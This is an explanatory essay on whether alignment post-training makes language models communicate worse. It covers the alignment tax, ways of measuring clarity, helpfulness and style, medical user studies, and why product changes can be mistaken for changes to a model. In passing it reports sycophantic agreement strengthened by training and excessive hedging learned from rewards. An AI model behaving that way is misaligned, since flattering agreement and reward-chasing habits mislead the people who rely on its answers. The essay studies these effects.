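# Measuring whether alignment training makes language models communicate worse

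## Alignment training and the complaint that it makes models write worse

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in two phases. In the first, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web, and the result is called a base model. The second phase, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a recognizable manner. Alignment training is the part of post-training that is meant to make a model follow people's intentions, avoid harm and show a chosen character. Much of the rest is meant to improve skills, such as solving math problems or writing code that runs.

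Researchers have worried for years that alignment training might make models less capable. Many users now complain that newer models give correct answers in prose that is hard to read, thin or mannered. This is a separate concern about communicative quality, meaning how well an answer conveys what the reader needs, not whether its content is correct. Whether training causes this, and which training, is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it may seem from the complaint.

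### From base model to assistant

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI illustrates the effect of post-training by giving two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order, a deadline in an online gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a finished assistant, produced two sentences saying that Bush was president and giving the dates of his two terms. Both outputs name the right man, so nearly all the difference is in communication, and the post-trained model communicates much better. The complaint therefore makes sense only if it concerns a particular training step, judged against the same model without that step, rather than assistants in general compared with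 base models.

The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It is still trained to predict the next word, but on different data. SFT has no reward in the strict sense. It trains the model to match the examples more closely, so if the examples are wordy, the model learns to be wordy.

Next comes preference optimization, which pushes the model towards answers that people, or another model, prefer. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a stand-in for human preference. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the reward model $r$ learns by minimizing

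$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. The assistant, written $\pi$, then trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.

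This step rewards whatever made the raters choose as they did, including correctness, tone, length and layout. Lambert describes the stage as largely a matter of style. Neither formula distinguishes raters who understood more from raters who were only more impressed.

Developers often do safety training by adding examples of harmful requests, with the behavior they want, to the SFT and preference data, rather than by using a separate algorithm. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used an open recipe in which safety examples made up 150,000 of 2.15 million SFT conversations and 26,000 of 270,000 preference pairs. Those examples mostly concern misuse, such as toxic text and dangerous capabilities.

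Character training shapes the assistant's persona. Frontier labs use it but publish few details, so the clearest account comes from an open imitation. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a poetic one and a loving one. They built DPO pairs in which the preferred answer came from a teacher model playing the persona and the rejected answer was the student model's ordinary one. The student then trained on reflections it wrote about its own character and on conversations it had with itself. When someone asks where to buy steroids, the resulting models all refuse, each in its own voice. The whole purpose of character training is to change the model's manner, so a change that readers dislike may be a bad decision, but it isn't an unintended side effect.

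The last ingredient is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how its checkers assign rewards. In mathematics, the program compares the model's result with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests. For precise instructions ("use at most two paragraphs"), the reward is 1 only if the answer meets every constraint. The mathematics checker gives a clear derivation and a nearly unreadable one the same reward if they end in the same number.

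Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's reasoning model took readers into account to some extent. About half of the roughly 105,000 prompts were mathematics and code, and about a fifth were general chat. For chat, a model judge (a language model that rates answers in place of a person) gave each answer a quality score between 0 and 1.

The purpose of training is therefore a better guide than the algorithm to whether it counts as alignment. SFT on examples of helpful conduct, preference optimization towards answers people like, safety training and character training all count, while RLVR on mathematics and code does not. The same algorithm can be used for alignment or for other purposes. For example, the DPO stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model was meant to teach better reasoning, and used answers from a large Qwen model as the preferred ones and answers from a tiny Qwen model as the rejected ones.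 It didn't use anyone's preferences, so there seems little reason to call that step alignment.

Commercial training recipes are even more complicated. The leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, and Lambert describes a now popular approach in which developers train separate specialist models, then merge their skills into one model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine such specialists. Two successive releases of a product can differ in dozens of ways, and outsiders rarely learn what changed.

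### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is a loss of capability or usefulness that alignment training causes. The idea is older than the complaint about prose, and the standard early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the base model GPT-3 using SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors supplied the example answers and the rankings. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus 3 points, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

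Meanwhile, the model scored below GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick a sensible continuation, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that if alignment reduces ability, developers may prefer models without it. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. This improved the scores on all four tests and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, though the other three stayed somewhat below. Increasing the drift penalty was much less effective. So even in the original example of an alignment tax, most of the loss was due to the particular training method.

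Notice which way the numbers ran. People liked the answers more while the test scores dropped. The present complaint is close to the reverse, with scores rising and readers unhappy, and the usual way of computing the tax would miss it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

the score $\Phi$ on a suite of general tests before safety training minus the score after it. Nothing stops anyone from letting $\Phi$ measure how well readers understand the answers. In practice it seldom does. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the "safety tax" purely as a drop in reasoning performance, so a model that kept its reasoning scores and became unreadable would have paid nothing.

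Tice and colleagues give one of the most careful such accounts. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training text of some of them. This puts the alignment step into base-model training, earlier than usual. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the baseline model picked the misaligned option in 34% of test scenarios, while the model trained with the added documents throughout picked it in 9%. They measured the loss in performance in the usual way, with benchmarks. The baseline averaged 49% across seven benchmarks, and the models with added documents averaged between 45% and 47%, depending on when the documents were added.

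Scores on individual tests changed by very different amounts, which the average doesn't show. In the 45% version, scores on two of the reasoning tests fell by 11 points each, while the score for following instructions did not change. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs, so they don't know how much of this is due to chance. The seven tests cover recall of facts, reasoning, arithmetic, following instructions and handling individual characters in words. "Minimal safety tax" is a fair summary of those results, but none of the tests measures whether an explanation is clear, so they don't show whether the quality of the writing changed.

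Relying on benchmarks to detect damage is odder in the case of character training, which is meant to change a model's manner. Maiya and colleagues checked whether their personas came across as coherent and realistic, but they tested for damage to general ability with common benchmarks, and found little or none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that studies of the alignment tax measure different aspects of the trade-off, and argues for measuring safety, preference and usefulness together. That would be an improvement, although researchers can easily end up measuring usefulness with just a benchmark score.

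### The complaint

At a developer town hall in January 2026, someone told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of the older GPT-4.5. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

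Altman's concession is better evidence than most, since he had every reason to defend the product, but he offered only a loose account of the cause. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.2 is also awkward because GPT-4.5 had a very large base model, too large to serve to millions of users by Lambert's account, and reportedly had rather light fine-tuning. Anyone who prefers its prose to GPT-5.2's may be responding to the base model as much as to training priorities. Complaints about a release also tend to cover several problems at once. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, passes on a reviewer's complaints about a "flatter tone", poor translation and forgotten details in long documents, of which only the first is plainly about communication.

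By autumn the claim had become stronger. In Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, a list of companies the incubator would like to fund, Jared Friedman wrote that models had become worse at writing as they improved at coding and mathematics. He called the problem structural, saying that the rewards that make models good at code "actively flatten voice and style". Mignon Fogarty, who writes a newsletter on AI for writers and marketers, quoted the passage in full on November 16 in *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (2026). Friedman gives no measurements, and his purpose is to interest founders in a business opportunity.

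Altman attributes the worse writing to neglect, which more attention would fix, while Friedman attributes it to the coding rewards themselves, so attention alone might not be enough. Neither blames alignment training in the narrow sense, nor do Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), whose *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* is the first academic study to take up the question directly. They found that frontier models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, and *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) quotes them attributing this to optimization for "math, code, and reasoning".

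Lambert does blame alignment training, at least in part. In *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that preference training averages over many users' tastes and so suppresses quirks, that style competes with many other objectives, and that developers train models to be neutral when the best writing has an opinion. He adds that there is little money in good prose, which is closer to Altman's explanation. His experience of training models gives his argument some weight, but he reports no controlled comparison.

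### What the complaint would have to show

"Alignment training made the model communicate worse" is a short sentence that needs four things to be true.

1. The model's outputs changed.
2. A named training step caused the change.
3. The change is worse for the readers the answers are meant for.
4. The difference is larger than chance and errors of judgment would produce.

The first premise is the easiest to establish. Fogarty reports a count by Parse, which put the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found that newer versions used "I'd" far more often. This is evidence that the outputs changed, but not of what caused the change or whether it does harm. Altman, Friedman and Lambert disagree about the second premise, which requires identifying the specific kind of training responsible. If coding rewards caused the change, users are right to complain, but the claim about alignment training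 is still false. The third needs evidence about readers, some of whom may just be tired of AI prose. The fourth matters because raters disagree; InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

One InstructGPT example can be used to test the premises. The prompt asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT's answer began with a statement that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed the factors involved, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues counted this as excessive hedging. They suspected that it came partly from their instructions to contractors to reward epistemic humility, which may have taught the reward model to favor answers that hedge. This is a plausible account of how a small bias in a reward becomes a habit, similar to the explanation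 for some OpenAI models' later overuse of goblins. But they did not retrain the model without that instruction, so the second premise remains a suspicion. On the third, a reader who wanted to know about the pumpkin would surely have liked a direct answer, although the direct answer GPT-3 gave was that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. The example can't establish the fourth premise, because it is a single prompt chosen to illustrate the fault.

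## Clarity, helpfulness and style as separate things to measure

Saying that one model communicates worse than another means little without specifying whether it is worse in clarity, helpfulness or style. For example, GPT-3 gave a clear but false answer about the pumpkin, and InstructGPT gave a true one that was slow to reach the point.

### Definitions

Clarity is how well the intended reader understands an answer and how much effort that takes. Measuring it requires testing both how accurately readers can report what the answer means and how much time or strain they needed to understand it. Clarity also depends on who is reading, so an answer can't be scored for clarity until the intended reader is specified.

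Helpfulness is whether, after reading the answer, the reader can do what they wanted, such as fixing a tap or deciding whether to see a doctor. A fair measure compares readers with similar people who didn't see the answer, because many readers would have succeeded without it.

The content of an answer is its claims and the certainty expressed in each. Its style is the choices that can change while the content stays the same, such as vocabulary, sentence structure, order, layout and tone. Replacing "use" with "utilize" changes only the style, while replacing "will" with "might" changes the content. Making an answer longer changes its style if the addition repeats a point, and its content if it adds a fact. No style is better or worse in itself, so a change in style is a loss only if it harms something else, such as comprehension.

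All of these differ from correctness, which is whether the claims are true, and from being liked. Paired preference judgments mostly measure liking.

ISO's 2023 standard *Plain language* defines plain language as communication in which the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. This combines clarity and helpfulness, which makes sense as advice to writers. Measuring the two separately helps to find out what went wrong with a model, because a reader can understand every word of an answer and still be unable to use it.

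### Comprehension, reading time and readability formulas

The most direct way to measure clarity is to test people on what they have read. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) did this at Google with 4,563 people and 31 difficult excerpts from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Participants read the original, a version simplified by Google's Gemini model, or both, and answered two five-option multiple-choice questions about each text. Readers of the originals got 44.3% right, and readers of the simplified versions got 48.2%. On biomedical papers the gain was 14.6 points. So a post-trained model can write more clearly than human experts when asked, though Google's prompt first went through 824 rounds of automatic refinement.

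Good comprehension tests are hard to design. In pilot studies, people given long texts ended up searching for the right passage, and many wrote free-text answers too brief to score. People who already knew the subject could also answer without relying on the text. Guidroz and colleagues therefore used short excerpts and screened out people educated in the subject, which made the results easier to interpret but the test less like ordinary chatbot use. Participants' self-reported confidence rose significantly in more subject areas than their accuracy did, so confidence is a poor substitute for a comprehension test.

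Comprehension scores don't measure effort, since two people can both answer correctly even if one of them had to read the paragraph three times. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, measured effort by tracking eye movements. Their 638 adult participants read paragraphs from 30 Guardian articles, some in the original and some in a version that language teachers had simplified, so the content stayed roughly constant while the writing changed. Native speakers read the simplified versions about 12 milliseconds per word faster, and non-native speakers about 32. Per-word times don't account for length, so a long answer can take a long time to read even if each word is quick.

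The same data allowed a test of readability formulas, which many people use as a shortcut. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, for example, estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

Shuffling the words within each sentence would make a text unintelligible but leave this score unchanged. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested whether the difference between each measure's scores for an original text and its simplified version predicted the difference in reading ease. Most traditional formulas did poorly, as did commercial systems for schools and ratings by frontier models, including GPT-5. The best predictor overall was surprisal, $-\log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$, which is high when a language model gives a word a low probability in its context. Asking one model to grade the readability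 of another's prose is therefore a weak measure of clarity, at least for adults reading the news.

### Length, grammar and "slop"

In Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, the target is padding. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough: 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 inputs so vague or empty that the model should do little more than ask what the user means. For each prompt $i$ they wrote a minimal sufficient answer of $B_i$ characters. A model's answer of $L_i$ characters then scores

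$$\max(0,\; L_i - B_i),$$

and the model's overall score is the average of its medians in the three categories. When the prompt asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all added its diameter in miles and kilometers, among other things.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the best score of the 76 models, with about 23 excess characters. GPT-5.2 came ninth with 87, which suggests that padding on simple questions wasn't the main thing that bothered users about its writing. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation.

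Borisov and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, since nearly any assistant would get such easy prompts right. This omission would matter on harder questions, because any answer shorter than the minimal one gets a perfect score, even if it is useless. Most questions, such as how to deal with a difficult colleague, also have no agreed minimal answer.

To measure style, linguists count grammatical features and compare the rates with those in human text. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with the original continuations. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("ensuring a smooth experience") at 5.3 times the human rate and nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", at 2.1 times.

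People also differ from one another, so the gap between a model's profile and a human one has to be judged against the variation within human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales each gap by how much consecutive passages of human writing differ. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models with human writing in five genres, from casual conversation to academic papers. Every model was further from the human texts than one sample of human texts was from another. But Nieth and colleagues point out that the text closest to the human profile need not be fluent, accurate or convincing.

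Unusual prose isn't always harder to read, either. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that recent models write longer sentences than human journalists, with less varied words and grammar, yet their text is easier to parse. If predictable words are easier to read, as the eye-tracking results suggest, formulaic prose could even be quick to read. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 passages from research papers on language technology. A panel of 20 experts rated the polished versions more understandable and more exciting overall, even though they had longer and more complex words. Predicting the clarity ratings from vocabulary alone would have given the wrong answer, but this was a small pilot, and it measured how clear the text felt, not how well readers understood it.

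Marking specific faults in a text comes closer to measuring what people complain about. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI text. They reduced the definitions to seven kinds of fault: low information density, irrelevance, factual error, bias, and problems of structure, coherence and tone. Professional copy-editors then marked these faults in news articles and in short answers to search queries.

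The editors agreed fairly well about which passages were bad, with 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapping with another's. But they hardly agreed on whether a whole text was slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. In news articles, the label was mostly associated with faults of style, relevance, density and bias. In the search answers, it was associated with poor structure and factual errors, so a slop rating partly measures correctness. GPT-5 and two other models, given the same guide, agreed with the editors at about the level expected by chance.

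### When the model knows and the user doesn't

None of this shows whether an answer helped anyone. Finding that out requires giving people a task. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reported an unusually direct test. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

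| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

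The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, apparently because users left out details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of what the model needed, and a good doctor would have asked for the rest. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

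Users then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. This may be partly because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while users listed only 1.33. But users also weren't good at choosing among the suggestions. 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct, compared with 34.0% of those the models suggested, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random.

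Benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions matched to the scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with another language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

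The study used models from 2024 and participants who acted out someone else's symptoms, so the size of the gap may be quite different for a real patient using a current model. The study is convincing evidence that a model's test scores can fail to match how helpful it is, but not that alignment training causes the mismatch, because it included no versions of the models without that training.

### Four hard cases

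Suppose someone asks which box to tick on a tax form, gets four complete and correct pages in easy sentences, and gives up. The answer is both unhelpful and unclear, because finding the relevant line is part of the effort of understanding it. A readability formula would not detect the problem, and neither would a comprehension test on any one paragraph. Bean's participants may have had a mild version of this problem when the right condition appeared on the screen among several wrong ones.

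A short answer can fail in the opposite way. "Spray the mold with bleach, wait ten minutes and wipe it off" is clear, but it is dangerously unhelpful to someone who has just used an acidic descaler on the same tiles, because the mixture could release chlorine gas. The answer would still score well on most of the instruments, including a comprehension test that covers only the answer's content. Test writers need to base their questions on what the reader needs to know. Guidroz and colleagues wrote theirs without seeing the simplified texts, so a simplification that dropped an important point could lower its readers' scores.

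Dense answers are harder to judge because they may suit an expert and baffle a novice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to patients' questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, though with so few raters this is only suggestive. Averaging clarity ratings from experts and novices would describe neither group. ISO gives priority to the primary audience when readers' needs conflict. For a chatbot that knows nothing about the user, that audience is presumably the people who usually ask that question in those words.

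An appealing answer can still mislead. If its claims are false, the reader may understand it perfectly, and the failure is one of correctness. If every claim is true but readers come away with a false belief, the failure is also one of clarity, and comprehension questions can detect it if they are about the subject rather than the wording. Ratings don't reliably catch misleading answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, laypeople rated all the models favorably, while physicians saw clear differences between them. One of Bean's participants explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

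A model's errors can mislead professionals too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions without being told that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. Their accuracy improved, but their misplaced trust also increased. An average gain in helpfulness can therefore hide harm in the cases where the model is wrong, which is a good reason to report those cases separately.

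### One question, two answers

A driver at a filling station asks a chatbot what to do after putting petrol in a diesel car. Here are two made-up answers.

> **A.** Don't switch on the ignition. That would send petrol from the tank to the fuel pump and injectors, and petrol can ruin them. Put the car in neutral, push it somewhere safe and call a breakdown service to drain the tank.

> **B.** Misfuelling is a common occurrence, and prompt action can make a significant difference. Petrol reduces lubrication of the fuel pump, potentially causing extensive damage to the injection system. Avoidance of ignition activation is therefore essential, ensuring that contamination stays within the tank. Following relocation of the vehicle to a safe position in neutral, arrangement of professional drainage of the tank represents the appropriate next step.

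The answers give the same advice and nearly the same content, so they differ mostly in style. The length score uses an assumed minimal sufficient answer of 73 characters, including the final period: "Don't switch on the ignition. Call a breakdown service to drain the tank." The entries for comprehension, task success and liking are guesses, because only real readers could supply them.

| Instrument | Answer A | Answer B |
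|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correct | Correct |
| Excess length | 144 characters | 384 characters |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 5.0 | 14.7 |
| Nouns ending in "-tion" or "-ment" | 1 in 41 words | 9 in 65 words |
| Present participial clauses | 0 | 2 |
| Slop categories | None | Density, tone |
| Comprehension: "May you start the engine to move the car?" | Nearly everyone right | Slower, with more errors |
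| Task success: the ignition stays off | Very likely | Less likely |
| Liking | Unknown | Unknown |

Most rows of the table favor A, but some are stronger evidence than others. The noun and clause counts show only that B is different. The grade level is weak evidence that B is harder to read. The comprehension and task rows would be decisive. Sentence order may affect those results more than vocabulary does, since a driver has to read 28 words of B before reaching the part about the ignition.

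A's 144 excess characters aren't necessarily a fault, either. Most of them explain why the ignition must stay off, and a driver who knows the reason may be less tempted to start the engine to clear the pump for the next customer. A rater at a desk, who isn't dealing with a car, might well like B more because it seems more thorough.

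## Showing that training, and not something else, caused the change

The two answers about petrol in a diesel car give the same advice, so if drivers understood one better than the other, the style would be the likely reason. But two models rarely differ in only one way, so to attribute a change to a training step, we need to know how the new model would have written without that step.

### The model that would have existed otherwise

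The effect of a training step is the difference between the model that went through it and the model that would have existed if the developers had left it out and kept everything else the same. Averaged over prompts, that is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\,Q(M_{\text{with}}, x) - Q(M_{\text{without}}, x)\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $P$ is the mix of prompts that people send, and $Q(M, x)$ is the quality of model $M$'s answer on the chosen measure, such as readers' comprehension. A loss in quality gives a negative $\Delta$ but a positive alignment tax. A side effect is an effect of this kind on something the step was not meant to change.

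Developers can test whether a training step caused a change by copying a model, training one copy with the step and the other without it, and comparing the two. But this is expensive, and outsiders can't do it with a commercial model, so most of the evidence comes from weaker comparisons.

The formula does not specify which prompts to use, and the average depends on them. Training that makes a model brief may help people who ask which planet is largest but hurt people who ask how to contest a parking fine. The formula also does not specify whether "without the step" means skipping it, which leaves the model with less training in total, or replacing it with the same amount of training on neutral material. These can give different results. Chance affects both training and answering, so $\Delta$ is also an average over repeated training runs and answers.

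The table ranks the usual comparisons from weakest to strongest.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One release and the next | Often only the product's name | Base model, training data, prompt format, product settings, chance |
| Base model and finished assistant | Base-model training | Prompt format, any of the post-training steps, chance |
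| Adjacent checkpoints of an open model | All training before the stage | Anything else in the same stage, chance |
| Matched checkpoints | All training except one component | The mere fact of extra training, chance |
| Matched checkpoints, plus a control trained in the opposite direction | Also the amount of training and the conversations in it | Other differences between the two sets of training texts, chance |

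In all of these, the researcher also has to hold three settings constant. Sampling settings control how randomly the model picks each word and how many attempts it gets. The system prompt contains instructions that the developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Reasoning effort is how long the model works on a problem before answering. Anyone who downloads an open model can control all three, but users of a commercial product often can't see them.

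### One release against the next

Users nearly always compare releases, because releases are all they see. In 2023, when many people believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions and found a large fall in accuracy at recognizing prime numbers. A critique titled *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. It added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In most cases neither version checked for divisors, so the two versions were equally poor at recognizing primes and differed only in which answer they guessed.

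The coding test had a similar flaw, which made a change in communication look like a loss of programming skill. The June version added text around its code, and the test marked the output as a failure because it no longer ran without editing.

Chen and colleagues later reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling primes from composites still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed the drop partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to. So GPT-4's behavior really had changed, but comparing two releases couldn't identify the training responsible.

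Those tests did use fixed model versions through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use a model directly. A web chatbot can change even when its underlying model does not. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tracked how highly xAI's Grok 4 rated a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the web version's ratings ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, with no new version announced, they ranged from 70 to 75. The average through the API was 24.8 both times. The most likely explanation is a new system prompt on the website.

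The same model can also behave differently depending on which company runs it. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply. *AgentProv* (2026) reports a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, in which 44% departed from the model's official prompt format. Some inserted hidden system prompts. Public preference rankings can have this problem too. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing models, reports that the site at first ran open models without system prompts, while commercial models typically came with theirs.

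### Three product changes that looked like a worse model

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that Claude had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, with shallower reasoning. Users could easily have concluded that Anthropic had changed the model.

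Anthropic's postmortem that April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three product changes. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes worked for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In internal tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much less waiting. Users noticed the loss of intelligence, but most stayed on the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

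On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug. The company meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the software kept deleting it at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and picked odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. It described idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 on his computer and guessed that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

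The last change was an instruction to be brief, which was meant to improve communication. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16, was wordier than its predecessor, so the system prompt told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed that the instruction made coding performance 3% worse for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

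The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, erratic decline. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the problems, partly because many staff used a different version of the software and two unrelated changes hid the bug.

Anthropic had an interest in clearing its models, and it published few test results. But its explanation fits the symptoms, and InfoQ judged that it closely matched Laurenzo's findings, though it didn't confirm all of them. Anthropic also said that developers who used the same models through the API were unaffected, as one would expect if the product was at fault. Claude Code had become worse, as users said, but Claude's training wasn't the cause.

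The episode also shows that different default settings can easily spoil a comparison between models. After the fixes, Claude Code ran Opus 4.7 at extra-high effort by default and all other models at high effort. Anyone who compared Opus 4.7's explanations with Opus 4.6's on the default settings was comparing two levels of effort as well as two models.

### Base model against finished assistant

Comparing an open base model with the assistant that developers made from it avoids most of these problems, because the researcher runs both. But assistants are trained on conversations in a chat template, a format with special markers that show who is speaking, and those markers may mean nothing to a base model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered chat-formatted prompts with gibberish, so it used plain text for that model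 instead. On prompts about introspection, the word "philosophy" appeared at a rate of 34% for the assistant and under 9% for the base model. The paper acknowledges that some of that gap may come from the prompt format.

Giving both models plain text can also bias the comparison. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave base and instruction-tuned models identical prompts, then retested 21 of the tuned models with questions in each model's own template, because the identical prompts might have been unfair to them.

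A better approach is to test the base model and the assistant each with plain prompts and with the chat template, as in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026). If the gap between the models is about the same in both formats, the format probably isn't the cause. If the gap appears only in the chat format, the trained behavior depends on the template. For example, *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that switching the template on or off changes how assistants refer to themselves, even though the weights stay the same.

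Comparison with the base model can also show that training strengthened an existing trait. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept the phrasing fixed and searched the base and assistant versions of a model for the components that lead it to agree with a user's stated opinion. The base model already had these components, but the ten strongest had more than twice as much effect in the assistant (0.116 compared with 0.051). The components that retrieve the answer had barely changed.

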